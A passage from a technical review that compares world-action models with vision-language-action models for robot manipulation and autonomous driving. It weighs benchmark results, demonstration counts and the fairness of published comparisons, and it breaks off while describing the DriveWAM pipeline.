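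Mimic-video needed more data on a real robot, which had two Franka arms with 16-joint humanoid hands. The researchers fine-tuned the generator on a 200-hour collection and trained separate action networks for two tasks, one on 512 demonstrations totaling 1 hour 33 minutes and the other on 480 totaling 2 hours 14 minutes. The totals are short because each demonstration lasts only 11 to 17 seconds. The policy scored 93.0% at sorting packages and 72.0% at stowing a measuring tape in a box. A much smaller policy without a video generator scored 74.1% and 42.6%, even though it had extra cameras on the wrists. That policy isn't a VLA, so this result supports the first claim, about small amounts of data, but doesn't bear on the comparison with VLAs.

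*SpatialVAM* (2026) reports training a policy with even fewer demonstrations, five for each of seven tasks from Meta-World, another set of simulated tasks. The policy succeeded in 89.1% of 175 attempts. With the same demonstrations, DreamZero succeeded in 61.1%, and Diffusion Policy, a standard method without a pretrained video generator, in 37.7%.

SpatialVAM and DreamZero both build on versions of the Wan video generator, so video pretraining can't explain SpatialVAM's lead. SpatialVAM receives a three-dimensional scan of the scene and redraws it from three fixed viewpoints. It predicts the position of the robot's hand as a bright spot moving through each view, then uses geometry to work out where the hand should go. DreamZero has to learn from the demonstrations how flat pictures relate to movement in space, and 35 demonstrations is very little for a model of that size. DreamZero never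 opened the door in 25 attempts, although it opened the tap every time. SpatialVAM therefore needs less robot data partly because it has better sensors and a more convenient way of representing actions.

The paper also tested its method with ten demonstrations per task, and reports gains over other methods of 15% in simulated kitchens and 16% with a real Franka arm. The kitchen comparison included Cosmos Policy, which had previously learned to fold a shirt from 15 demonstrations. A version of Cosmos Policy without pretraining also learned that task fairly well.

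### Thousands of hours in the middle

Other systems need few demonstrations of each task after extensive training on robot data. Li and colleagues trained LingBot-VA on about 16,000 hours of action-labelled recordings before giving it any of the test tasks. One operator working 2,000 hours a year would need about eight years to record that much, although some of the data came from simulation and some from people using hand-held grippers.

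After this training, they fine-tuned LingBot-VA and π0.5 on 50 demonstrations of each real task and gave each policy 20 attempts. The results for four of the six tasks were:

| Task | LingBot-VA success | π0.5 success | LingBot-VA progress | π0.5 progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make breakfast | 75% | 70% | 97% | 73% |
| Pick up screws | 70% | 50% | 83% | 74% |
| Unpack a delivery | 65% | 25% | 85% | 73% |
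| Fold clothes | 35% | 30% | 49% | 63% |

Fifty demonstrations were enough for LingBot-VA to perform usefully on the first three tasks, but not on folding clothes, where π0.5 got further on average. LingBot-VA also inserted three tubes in only 40% of attempts. Li and colleagues say their model did better on every task by both measures, but the clothes-folding scores contradict this.

The breakfast scores also conflict with the stated rule that an attempt succeeds only if every step does. All 14 of the π0.5 attempts marked as successes include at least one failed step, such as not pouring the water, so under the rule π0.5 would have a success rate of zero on this task. Either the step scores are wrong or the judges applied a looser standard to π0.5, and in both cases the 75% and 70% don't measure the same thing.

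Li and colleagues also cut the number of demonstrations to ten. LingBot-VA then beat π0.5 by 15.6% in progress at making breakfast and by 10.3% on the easier version of RoboTwin, the simulated benchmark for two arms. This is better evidence for the second claim, that WAMs need less data than VLAs, because it compares LingBot-VA with a real pretrained VLA given the same demonstrations. But the two models differed in their robot pretraining, so the video backbone may not fully explain the lead.

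To measure what the 16,000 hours of robot recordings contributed, the researchers fine-tuned Wan 2.2, the video generator LingBot-VA started from, directly on RoboTwin. It succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the version trained on the recordings first. On three-step tasks, the gap grew from 12 points to 26. Video pretraining alone accounted for most of the performance on simple tasks, but the robot recordings helped much more on longer ones.

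Stanford's OpenWAM shows an even larger effect of the middle layers on LIBERO-Long. Success rose from 68.4% to 97.8% after training on more than 10,000 hours of robot video and a causal adaptation, which makes the generator predict each frame only from earlier ones, as a robot has to. The gain combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much the video training contributed alone, but it required no change in the number of demonstrations a user has to supply.

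The collections have continued to grow. *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control* describes LingBot-VA 2.0, which keeps the earlier robot data and adds thousands of hours each of new robot demonstrations and first-person video of people working with their hands. The human video belongs to the action-labelled layer because every frame comes with the position of both hands and 22 finger angles per hand. Software converts the finger positions into how far an imaginary gripper would be open, so that the robot can learn when to grasp. Being-H0.7 uses 200,000 hours of human video and 15,000 hours of robot data, compared with the 62 hours of robot data used for V-JEPA 2-AC.

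The number of demonstrations needed per task has fallen. LingBot-VA 2.0 used 20 for each of four real tasks, where its predecessor had used 50, and it outperformed both its predecessor and π0.5 when all three were trained on the same 20. Its developers say it can adapt from 10 to 15. In their test, a robot trained on 15 demonstrations of each of four tasks, then moved new combinations of the same kinds of objects after being shown a video of a person doing so. On RoboTwin, where every policy trains on 550 demonstrations per task, LingBot-VA 2.0 averaged 93.6% and its predecessor 92.2%. If the extra pretraining helps much, it must do so on tasks with few demonstrations or in unfamiliar scenes, which a benchmark with so many demonstrations can hardly measure.

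Systems that added no broad collection of robot action data, such as mimic-video, SpatialVAM and Cosmos Policy, have learned particular tasks from a few demonstrations, mostly in scenes like those they trained on. DreamZero handled new places and made some progress on new tasks, but only after training on hundreds of hours of data from one robot. The user of a finished model may need very little data in either case. The approaches differ in how much the robot can do outside its demonstrations and in who had to record the rest of the data.

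The table lists the data each system trained on during or after its general pretraining. A dash means that the figures above give no amount for that layer.

| System and test | General video | Domain video | Action-labelled data | Target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero, AgiBot | Wan 2.1 generator | None added | 500 hours, same robot | None for the main tests; 12 to 40 hours for each of three tasks |
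| DreamZero, nine unseen tasks | Wan 2.1 generator | None added | 500 hours, same robot | 12 minutes of human video or 20 minutes of YAM video, without actions |
| DreamZero, YAM | Wan 2.1 generator | None added | 500 hours, similar robot | 30 minutes |
| DreamZero, Franka | Wan 2.1 generator | None added | DROID, over 50,000 recordings | None |
| mimic-video, LIBERO | Cosmos generator | Footage of LIBERO tasks | None added | 1 to 50 demonstrations per task |
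| mimic-video, real robot | Cosmos generator | 200 hours | None added | 1 hour 33 minutes or 2 hours 14 minutes per task |
| SpatialVAM | Wan 2.2 generator | None added | None added | 5 or 10 demonstrations per task |
| Cosmos Policy, shirt folding | Cosmos generator | None added | None added | 15 demonstrations |
| LingBot-VA | Wan 2.2 generator | None added | 16,000 hours, many robots | 50 demonstrations per real task |
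| LingBot-VA 2.0 | Web images and video | None added | Thousands of hours from robots and thousands from human hands | 20 demonstrations per real task |
| Being-H0.7 | – | 200,000 hours of human video | 15,000 hours from robots | – |
| OpenWAM, LIBERO-Long | – | Over 10,000 hours of robot video | – | LIBERO demonstrations |

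## Whether world-action models beat vision-language-action models on equal terms

A policy that learns a task from 15 or 20 demonstrations saves data only if a good VLA needs more. NVIDIA argues that VLAs do need more. The direct test would train both kinds of policy on increasing amounts of the same robot data and record how much each needs to reach a given success rate. If n(s) is the number of demonstrations a policy needs to succeed at rate s, the saving is

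n_VLA(s) / n_WAM(s)

In a hypothetical example, a WAM succeeds 80% of the time after 20 demonstrations, while a VLA succeeds 65% of the time after 20 and needs 40, twice as many, to reach 80%. After 200 demonstrations, both might succeed 95% of the time. A test with only 200 demonstrations would show no difference, and a test with only 20 would show a 15-point gap but not how many demonstrations the WAM saves. Most published comparisons use a single amount of data, so they measure final success or robustness instead of data efficiency.

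### What a fair test holds fixed

In an ideal comparison, the two policies would differ only in what their backbones learned before any robot training. They would have similar parameter counts, the same action network, and the same camera and joint inputs. They would train on the same robot data with the same amount of compute, and either both or neither would have had earlier robot training. The same people would test both policies without knowing which was which.

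These details can change a score by more than the usual gap between a WAM and a VLA. In *VLANeXt Family*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) built a VLA one design choice at a time and tested each version on a group of tasks from LIBERO-Plus, the altered version of LIBERO. Replacing PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0 and π0.5, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL raised success from 18.9% to 64.8%. Adding a wrist camera to a later version raised success from 56.2% to 80.5%. All of these policies were VLAs, so a gap between a WAM and a single VLA may come from the choice of VLA.

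The software implementation can also change a model's score. π0's published score on LIBERO-Plus is 53.6%, but *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 69.4% from a rerun with a different implementation.

A typical comparison is between LingBot-VA and π0.5, which differ in backbone, size, earlier robot data and use of past images. The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports that, according to researchers, no controlled study had compared the architectures under identical conditions. Later studies have come closer, but none matches every factor.

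### The VLA to beat

The strongest VLA training method, developed by Physical Intelligence for π0.5 and related models, aims to train a vision-language model to control a robot while preserving what it learned in pretraining. Software first compresses recorded movements into codes from a fixed list. The vision-language model learns to predict these codes one after another, as it already predicts words. A separate action network, trained with flow matching, turns the model's internal activations into smooth, continuous movements.

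The action network starts from random weights, so its early errors are large. If training also used them to adjust the backbone, it could overwrite much of what the backbone had learned from images and text. Engineers therefore let the action network read from the backbone but use its errors to adjust only its own weights. The backbone learns about movement only from the codes. It also keeps training on captions, questions about pictures and the location of objects, so that it can still recognise objects people ask for, such as a colander.

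The last ingredient is broad robot data. For π0.5, Zhang and colleagues list 400 hours of mobile manipulation, tabletop recordings from many places, recordings from many kinds of robot, and examples of jobs broken into steps. A VLA without this training is a much weaker baseline for judging a WAM.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, policies that output discrete codes did worse than policies that output continuous movements. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, the simplest codes gave 74.6% success and flow matching gave 80.0%. The tests support using a continuous action network, but they provide little evidence about how best to train the backbone. The codes in these tests were the robot's actual commands, whereas the strongest recipe uses codes to train the backbone and flow matching to produce the final movement.

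### Finished models in changed conditions

Zhang and colleagues measured robustness on LIBERO-Plus and on a similar version of RoboTwin that they built. They mostly tested policies that other laboratories had released, but for RoboTwin they fine-tuned π0.5 themselves on all 27,500 demonstrations.

| RoboTwin test | LingBot-VA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 92.1% | 78.4% |
| Extra objects on the table | 87.9% | 56.8% |
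| Noisy images | 80.9% | 64.9% |
| Different starting pose | 36.2% | 27.6% |
| Moved camera | 28.9% | 45.6% |
| All seven kinds of change | 74.2% | 58.6% |

LingBot-VA scored 15.6 points higher than π0.5 overall, but it had already led by 13.7 points on the original tasks. The changes lowered its score by 18 points and π0.5's score by 20. On this evidence, the WAM was better at RoboTwin but only slightly more robust. It did much better than π0.5 with clutter but much worse with a moved camera, perhaps because its video predictions depend on a familiar viewpoint.

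The order reverses on LIBERO-Plus, where π0.5 scored 85.7%, the highest in the study. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists LingBot-VA at 69.5%. Both models had broad robot training, so neither benchmark isolates the value of video pretraining.

Cosmos Policy is more relevant to data needs because it had no broad robot training. It still scored 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus, close to π0.5's score. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining reduces the need for diverse robot data. However, Wu and colleagues' VLA scored 83.9% after training only on LIBERO demonstrations. They trained a separate policy for each of the four task groups, which may have helped. Still, a carefully designed VLA can apparently be as robust without a video backbone or a large robot dataset, at least on this benchmark.

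In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) tested seven public models on LIBERO, measuring how they moved as well as whether they succeeded. Most of the WAMs and VLAs succeeded between 95% and 98% of the time, but Cosmos Policy displaced objects it should have left alone only about a twentieth as far as π0.5 did. It also moved the target object away from its goal less often. These measurements are useful because a robot that sweeps other objects aside while completing a task would get the same success score as a careful one.

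These results don't clearly show a benefit from video pretraining, though. Fast-WAM, which has a video backbone, disturbed other objects as much as the VLAs did. VLA-JEPA disturbed them far less, although it starts from a vision-language model and learns to predict features. Mai and colleagues count VLA-JEPA as a WAM because it trains on future prediction, but the claim about web video depends on the model a policy starts from.

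Mai and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into individual features, to look for features that anticipate later frames or actions. These made up 53.2% of the active features in LingBot-VA's video stream, but at most 1.2% of those in any part of the three VLAs. A network that generates future video almost certainly needs such features, so their presence doesn't show that they improve control. The researchers describe their evidence as associative, not causal.

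Their RoboTwin results show how much depends on the checkpoint, or saved version of a model. LingBot-VA succeeded in 81.6% of attempts and π0.5 in 44.3%, a gap of 37 points. Zhang and colleagues had found a gap of 14 points on the original tasks. The two studies used different scenes, but π0.5 failed while hardly moving in 53% of its attempts. These account for nearly all its failures, and could reflect a badly adapted checkpoint as easily as a lack of foresight.

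### Swapping the backbone

Wu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a matched test of backbones. They replaced the vision-language model in their finished VLA with the Wan 2.2 video generator and kept the rest of the setup as similar as they could. They trained every version on the full set of LIBERO demonstrations, with no earlier robot training.

| Backbone | What the policy learns to predict | LIBERO success |
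|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | Actions | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | Actions | 98.4% |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion | Actions | 95.6% |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion | Actions and video, with actions using the predicted future | 97.6% |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion | Actions and video, with actions using only the current frame | 98.2% |

The best WAM beat the smaller VLA by 0.8 points, but its backbone was more than twice as large. Against a VLA of similar size, it was 0.2 points behind. These differences are too small to choose a winner, since 0.8 points is 16 trials out of 2,000, a common number for this benchmark.

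In the row where Wan predicted only actions, it did worse than both VLAs, which suggests that web video alone does not give a policy a better starting point than images and text. Wan caught up only when it also learned to predict video of the robot. Yuan and colleagues had also found that predicting video during training helps, and here the benefit was large enough to make up for the weaker starting point.

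This experiment measures final success with 50 demonstrations per task, which leaves hardly any room to improve. Repeating it with five demonstrations, or one, would be far more useful. Pai and colleagues did reduce the data, but their VLA was much weaker than Wu and colleagues' VLA, which also had no robot pretraining. The tenfold reduction in data they found might be smaller against the better VLA.

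Wu and colleagues also added image prediction to the VLA without changing its backbone. On one group of LIBERO-Plus tasks, this raised success from 87.7% to 90.3% but took nearly three times as much training compute. They reached 93.1% with much less compute by instead splitting each predicted movement into slow and fast components and penalising errors in the slow ones more heavily. Comparisons with only a basic VLA therefore don't show whether future prediction is better than other ways of getting more out of the same demonstrations.

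### Adding prediction to the same model

Another way to compare the two fairly is to keep the same base model and change only what it learns to predict. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, training a policy to predict either actions alone, as a standard VLA does, or both actions and video.

On RoboCasa-GR1, a simulated humanoid benchmark with 24 tasks and 1,000 demonstrations of each, learning actions alone worked best. With that much data and test scenes like the training scenes, video prediction seems to have interfered with learning actions. On LIBERO-Plus, video prediction raised success from 78.0% to 81.2%. The gain was 13.3% when the camera moved, but video prediction didn't help when the robot's starting pose or the layout changed.

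Tang and colleagues also trained the policy to infer actions from video and to predict video from actions. Training on all the objectives from the start lowered success to about 77%, slightly worse than learning actions alone. Adding these two only for the last fifth of training raised it to 83.2%. A laboratory could therefore find that world modelling helps or hurts depending on when it introduces each objective.

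The study also tested how a policy uses the future frames it predicts. Adding noise to these frames changed the actions by less than 1%, while reversing their order reduced success on LIBERO-Plus by 24% to 32%. The policy evidently relies more on the order of events than on their exact appearance, which fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that a robot doesn't need a finished video.

To check the result on real recordings, Tang and colleagues trained policies on DROID and tested them on held-out tasks. Learning to predict video raised the share of action values close to the recorded ones from 49.9% to 51.8%. The test didn't run the policies on a robot, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would hold in closed-loop control. The study as a whole measures success and robustness, using one amount of data for each benchmark.

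Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, varied the number of demonstrations. They added four kinds of future prediction to a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL policy, all of which predict features instead of pixels. When demonstrations were scarce, the version that did best on ordinary LIBERO tasks used a separate predictor and passed its forecast to the action network. With half the demonstrations, it succeeded 96.5% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the plain VLA trained on all of them.

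At face value, that halves the demonstrations needed. The saving would be smaller if the plain VLA also did almost as well with half its data, which is quite possible on a benchmark this easy. The design also mattered, as a version that compressed its forecast into a few extra tokens got much worse with little data. It probably needed more demonstrations to learn what to put in those tokens. None of these policies used a pretrained video generator, so the experiment is evidence that predicting the future can save data, but it doesn't test whether pretraining on web video does.

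The gains were larger on harder tasks. Future prediction raised success on RoboTwin's longest tasks by 16.5 to 26.3 points, compared with 5.5 to 8.6 on the shortest. On four real tasks, two with moving objects, average success rose from 45.0% to between 56.3% and 73.8%. A policy that predicts motion can reach for where an object will be, instead of having to catch up with it by reacting only to the current image.

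Ma and colleagues then added prediction to π0.5, which had already been trained on a broad range of robot data. The table shows one design, in which a separate network predicts future features and shares its internal results with the action network.

| Starting model | RoboTwin test scenes | Actions only | With future prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, no robot training | Like the training scenes | 52.3% | 62.6% |
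| π0.5 | Like the training scenes | 69.1% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, no robot training | Randomised | 12.7% | 14.0% |
| π0.5 | Randomised | 46.4% | 49.7% |

In familiar scenes, adding future prediction raised success by 10 points for the Qwen3-VL policy but by 2 for π0.5, which had already learned from many robots. In randomised scenes, the gain was small for both, and starting from π0.5 made a far bigger difference than adding prediction, although the two models also differ in design. Another method of adding prediction lowered π0.5's success by more than five points, perhaps by disturbing what it had learned from robot data.

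### Why the studies disagree

In *OpenWAM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found no substantial overall gap between WAMs and VLAs on eight simulated benchmarks. But WAMs tended to do better in familiar conditions and VLAs in unfamiliar ones, which is almost the opposite of what Tang and colleagues concluded about where WAMs help. (Wang and Huang's model, OpenWAM-α, is different from Stanford's OpenWAM.)

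Wang and colleagues' cleanest comparison is between Fast-WAM and StarVLA, neither of which had robot pretraining. Fast-WAM did better on ordinary LIBERO and RoboTwin tasks, but StarVLA led 74.1% to 51.5% on LIBERO-Plus. They suggest that learning to predict video helps a policy fit its training data, but that errors in long predictions build up when the scene is unfamiliar.

That explanation doesn't fit Fast-WAM well, which doesn't generate future frames at run time. Tang and colleagues found that letting actions use predicted frames improved success on LIBERO-Plus by about 15% in two matched pairs of policies. Fast-WAM may therefore be a poor example of how WAMs perform in unfamiliar conditions. ImageWAM, another WAM without robot pretraining, predicts a single future frame instead of a clip and scored 83.1% on LIBERO-Plus.

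The representation a model predicts probably matters too. Fast-WAM and OpenWAM-α both predict the latents of the Wan autoencoder, which preserve fine detail, including noise. Both did badly when the images were noisy or the camera moved. Being-H0.7, which uses V-JEPA 2.1 features, scored 93.5% with noisy images, against 39.8% for OpenWAM-α. It also trained on much more single-arm data, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the features.

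Wang and colleagues found a clearer advantage for WAMs on real robots. In 120 attempts at six tasks with a Franka arm, OpenWAM-α succeeded 82.5% of the time, LingBot-VA 77.5% and π0.5 55.0%. They also fine-tuned OpenWAM-α and π0.5 for a pair of robot hands that OpenWAM-α had never trained on. OpenWAM-α stacked a toy tower in four of ten attempts, compared with one for π0.5, and collected shuttlecocks in six, compared with two. This is some of the better evidence that a WAM can adapt to an unfamiliar embodiment more easily than a strong VLA. But the two models were pretrained on different data, which for OpenWAM-α was about 6,400 hours of human and robot recordings, and OpenWAM-α's developers ran the comparison.

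### What a leaderboard can and can't settle

Independent leaderboards address the problem of developers testing their own models. On RoboArena, people at several laboratories run two policies on the same task with the same type of Franka arm, then judge which policy did better without knowing which is which. RoboArena combines many of these judgments into ratings.

In April 2026 DreamZero had a rating of 1750 and π0.5 had 1622. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, the chance that DreamZero wins a comparison is

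1 / (1 + 10^(−128/400)) ≈ 0.68

or about two wins in three. That is a solid lead on real robots, with tasks that NVIDIA didn't choose. It is also eight months old, so it says little about the newest policies of either kind.

DreamZero has 14 billion parameters, while π0.5 is built around a vision-language model with 3 billion, so the ratings can't separate the effect of size from the effect of video pretraining. They also don't show how much robot data each policy used or how its score would change with half as much. The claim that WAMs need less data depends on why one policy is better than another, though a company choosing a policy to install may not care about the reason.

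Rankings also differ between the real-robot and simulated versions of the RoboDojo benchmark. On the real-robot version, which has 18 tasks on three kinds of two-armed robot, Wang and colleagues report that OpenWAM-α came first with 24.4% success, while π0.5 had 12.8%. VLAs hold the top places in the simulated version. Success rates on the real robots are also far lower than on LIBERO, where nearly every model now scores above 95%, so a high LIBERO score doesn't imply reliable performance on real robots.

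### More robot data, and models that combine both approaches

Physical Intelligence reportedly found that world models' early advantage shrank as its VLA received more data. If so, this resembles what Ma and colleagues found in familiar scenes, where future prediction added much less to a VLA with broad robot training.

A shrinking advantage is compatible with NVIDIA's argument. If a policy learns from video what it would otherwise have to learn from robot data, the benefit should be greatest when robot data is scarce and fade as more is collected. Using a WAM could then spare a factory with one unusual arm much of its data collection, but might make almost no difference to a company that already has thousands of hours from its own robots. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that enough varied pretraining data can make up for the weaknesses of either approach, and that robot data close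 to the conditions of use still matters most.

The robotics company Generalist relies even more heavily on data. Instead of starting from a web-trained model, it trains its model GEN-1 on 500,000 hours of recordings from wearable devices, 31 times the action-labelled data behind LingBot-VA. This is an alternative to training on web video or on web images with text, but only for a company that can collect data on this scale.

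Other developers combine the two kinds of model. In Physical Intelligence's π0.7, a world model predicts images of the goal, and a VLA generates the actions to reach it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes UniWAM, which adds a reasoning module to a video generator and an action predictor. MOTUS pairs the Wan 2.2 video generator with a separate vision-language model.

In Zhang and colleagues' RoboTwin tests, MOTUS succeeded 71.5% of the time across all the changes, which placed it between π0.5 and LingBot-VA. When the robot started in a different pose, MOTUS kept an 85.0% success rate, while LingBot-VA's rate fell to 36.2%. But MOTUS had trained on 781,000 recordings from many kinds of robot, so its robustness may not come from its combination of backbones.

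## Turning a video model into a driving policy, and how much driving data it takes

A driving policy outputs far fewer numbers than a robot policy. At each moment, LingBot-VA uses fifteen numbers for each arm, while Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's driving VLA, uses two for a car. Alpamayo 1.5 describes the next 6.4 seconds as 64 pairs of numbers, each giving an acceleration and the path's curvature (Das, Buxbaum and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Efficient Adaptation of a Driving VLA to Class 8 Trucks*).

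A car's actions are also easier to recover from video than a robot's. When a car turns left, the view slides to the right, and when it speeds up, the lane markings pass faster. Software can therefore estimate much of what the driver did from video alone, but it can't estimate how hard a gripper squeezes that way. *VaViM and VaVAM* cites early work that estimates cars' paths from video, which could turn web footage into action-labelled data.

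Action-labelled data is hard to collect in robotics but fairly easy to collect in driving, because every trip in a suitably equipped car produces a demonstration. *DriveWAM* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's open PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset contains 306,152 clips of 20 seconds, or about 1,700 hours, which is more than three times DreamZero's 500 hours.

Driving logs lack dangerous moments. Most show a car staying in its lane at a steady speed. According to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), a policy can predict most of the future speed in such data by extrapolating the current speed, so it may learn to do that and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down.

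Other road users also react to what the car does, and a log records only their reactions to what the driver did. If a policy edges forward at a junction where the driver waited, the log can't show whether the crossing traffic would have braked. Reducing the hours of ordinary data needed is therefore less useful for a car than for a robot arm. Video pretraining would be more useful if it helped with situations that are rare in that data.

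### Tests against recordings and closed-loop tests

The simplest test compares the policy's planned path with the one the driver took. Its usual measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between planned and recorded positions:

ADE = (1/K) Σ ‖p̂ₖ − pₖ‖

Here pₖ is the recorded position at step k, p̂ₖ is the planned one, and K is the number of steps. A policy that merges a second later than the driver gets a worse score even if both choices were safe. *VaViM and VaVAM* also cites a small network that uses only the car's recent motion, without images, and scores about as well on such tests as far more complex systems.

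NAVSIM, the most widely used driving benchmark, checks the consequences of a plan. The policy gets camera images from one recorded moment and plans four seconds of driving, and software then works out where the plan would take the car. Li, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *DriveVLA-W0*, give the score as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, DAC whether it stays in the drivable area, EP how much progress it makes, TTC whether it keeps a safe time gap, and C how comfortable the ride is. The other terms are multiplied by NC and DAC, so a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero however smooth it is. The recorded human drives average 94.8 out of 100.

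NAVSIM is still a test against recordings, because the policy never sees a view that its own plan produced. In a second version, the policy plans again, but from a position near where the human driver was four seconds later. Closed-loop simulators such as AlpaSim, HUGSIM, Odyssey and NeuroNCAP rebuild real streets from driving recordings. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), AlpaSim can then render the street from new viewpoints when the car leaves the recorded path.

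### Learning from driving videos on YouTube

Valeo trained its policy, VaVAM, in three stages:

1. It pretrained the video model, VaViM, on more than 1,700 hours of front-camera footage from YouTube, with no record of steering or speed.
2. It fine-tuned VaViM on a mix of that footage and two research datasets, nuPlan and nuScenes, still using only the video.
3. It added an action module and trained the result to imitate the drivers in nuPlan and nuScenes, about 100 hours in all.

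Only the last stage uses action labels, so there is about 17 times as much domain video as action-labelled data. VaViM takes in eight frames, half a second apart, and learns to predict the 576 codes that represent each frame, with each code drawn from a list of 16,384. The action module turns random noise into a path of six positions over the next three seconds, using VaViM's internal activations and a command to go left, right or straight on. Like Fast-WAM, VaVAM generates no video while it drives.

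Valeo measured how the error in predicting video codes falls with more data and bigger models, and fitted this formula:

L(D, N) = L₀ + A·D^(−α) + B·N^(−β)

D is the number of training clips, N is the number of parameters, and L₀ is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The fitted exponents are α = 0.279 and β = 0.329, so doubling the data shrinks the second term by about 18%, and doubling the model shrinks the third by about 20%. The formula, which Valeo fitted to models with 185 and 318 million parameters, predicted the error of the 1.2-billion-parameter model to within 0.06%. By this measure, 1,700 hours of video was too little for a model of that size.

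More training data and larger policies also reduced error in tests against recorded drives. Valeo let each policy propose five paths and scored the one closest to the recorded path. On nuScenes, the smallest policy's error fell from 1.14 to 1.00 metres as the training data grew about 3.7-fold, and the largest policy's error fell to 0.80 metres.

The closed-loop results showed the opposite pattern. NeuroNCAP inserts a vehicle on a collision course into a simulated reconstruction of a street. The table gives results for oncoming vehicles.

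| Policy | Training data | Collisions | Mean distance from the reference path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 million parameters | Least | 44.4% | 2.62 m |
| 185 million | Most | 50.0% | 2.02 m |
| 318 million | Least | 53.6% | 1.69 m |
| 318 million | Most | 70.0% | 1.23 m |
| 1.2 billion | Most | 56.8% | 1.54 m |

Policies trained on more data followed the reference path more closely and hit the oncoming car more often, although the trend wasn't steady. With an intermediate amount of data, the 318-million-parameter policy collided only 48.4% of the time. Valeo suspects that imitation learning causes the extra collisions. The training recordings never show a driver leaving the path to avoid a crash, so a policy that imitates them better also stays closer to the path.

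The benchmark may also be partly responsible. Valeo accidentally produced a faulty policy that stayed entirely off the road, and it scored above 4 out of 5 for safety because it never met the oncoming cars. The smallest policies strayed furthest from the path, so some of their apparent safety could have the same cause. These results show that a lower error against recordings is no substitute for a closed-loop test, but they don't show that more data makes a policy drive worse.

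The largest VaVAM avoided more head-on collisions than UniAD, an older driving system that relies on hand-labelled data and collided 78.8% of the time. But it hit stationary obstacles in 41.4% of trials, whereas two simple rule-based systems that brake for anything ahead hit them in less than 10%. VaVAM seldom braked to a stop, even for a bus standing in the middle of the road. Valeo's main driving tests compare model sizes and amounts of data, but they don't compare the same policy with and without video pretraining, so they can't show how much less driving data the policy needed because of the YouTube footage.

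### Adding future images to a driving VLA

DriveVLA-W0 starts from a VLA instead of a video generator. Li, Shang and colleagues argue that a model with billions of parameters learns too little from a handful of path positions, so they also train theirs to predict images. Robotics researchers make the same argument about dense training targets in favor of WAMs.

The vision-language-action model (VLA) has two versions. One uses Emu3, which represents images as codes, and learns to predict the codes of each new frame from earlier frames and actions. The other uses Qwen2.5-VL, which has no such codes, so a separate diffusion model generates the next frame from the VLA's internal results, and its errors help train the VLA. Both versions add the image error to the action error during training and skip image generation when driving.

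Li and colleagues trained each version with and without image prediction on increasing amounts of data from a private driving dataset. The table shows the average error over three seconds, measured against recordings of 100 difficult scenes.

| Training frames | Emu3, actions only | Emu3, with images | Qwen2.5-VL, actions only | Qwen2.5-VL, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 2.85 m | 2.75 m | 3.15 m | 2.53 m |
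| 700,000 | 1.54 m | 1.60 m | 1.42 m | 1.34 m |
| 70 million | 1.48 m | 1.06 m | 1.11 m | 1.06 m |

They conclude that world modelling "amplifies the data scaling law", meaning that its benefit grows with the dataset. The Emu3 results fit this description. Image prediction cut the error by 4% with the least data, raised it slightly with ten times as much, and cut it by 29% with 70 million frames. For Qwen2.5-VL, the benefit shrank from 20% to 5% to 4% as the dataset grew.

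Emu3's large gain probably has more to do with its weak starting point. Without image prediction, increasing the training data a hundredfold from 700,000 frames improved Emu3 by only 4%, compared with 22% for Qwen2.5-VL. TransFuser, a 50-million-parameter policy with no language model, also beat the version of Emu3 trained without image prediction on the full dataset, with an error of 1.26 metres. Image prediction brought Emu3 level with Qwen2.5-VL, which already did well without it.

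The collision results are more favorable to the claim. With 70 million frames, image prediction cut predicted collisions by 20% for Emu3 and 16% for Qwen2.5-VL. But with 700,000 frames, it raised them by 11% for Qwen2.5-VL, so the benefit didn't grow smoothly on this measure either. All these collision counts come from checking plans against recorded scenes, as NAVSIM does.

The path errors of the Qwen2.5-VL version fit the idea that prediction helps most when action data is scarce, but those of the Emu3 version contradict it. A benefit that grew with the dataset would help a company with a large fleet, but it would do little for someone trying to train a policy on a few hours of driving data.

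A separate experiment comes closer to measuring the value of unlabelled driving video. Li and colleagues pretrained the Emu3 version on nuPlan before fine-tuning it on NAVSIM's training scenes. It scored 80.7 on NAVSIM without the extra pretraining, 84.1 after pretraining on video alone, and 85.6 after pretraining on video with actions, so most of the gain came without action labels. Because nuPlan's footage is similar to NAVSIM's, this is evidence for pretraining on similar driving video rather than on web video in general.

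They also found that the best way to produce actions depends on the amount of data. A module that outputs the whole path at once performed best on NAVSIM's 103,000 frames but worst on the 70 million private frames, where predicting the path one code at a time performed best. A design that saves data in a small experiment may therefore be the wrong choice for a large fleet.

### A general video generator as a driving policy

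DriveWAM borrows most directly from robotics. Its backbone is the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 video generator, and Shi and colleagues started from the base checkpoint that LingBot-VA's developers had released. For every four seconds of driving, DriveWAM goes through these steps:

1. A frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, receives the latest image, the car's recent motion and the route command, and writes a short instruction such as to yield or merge.
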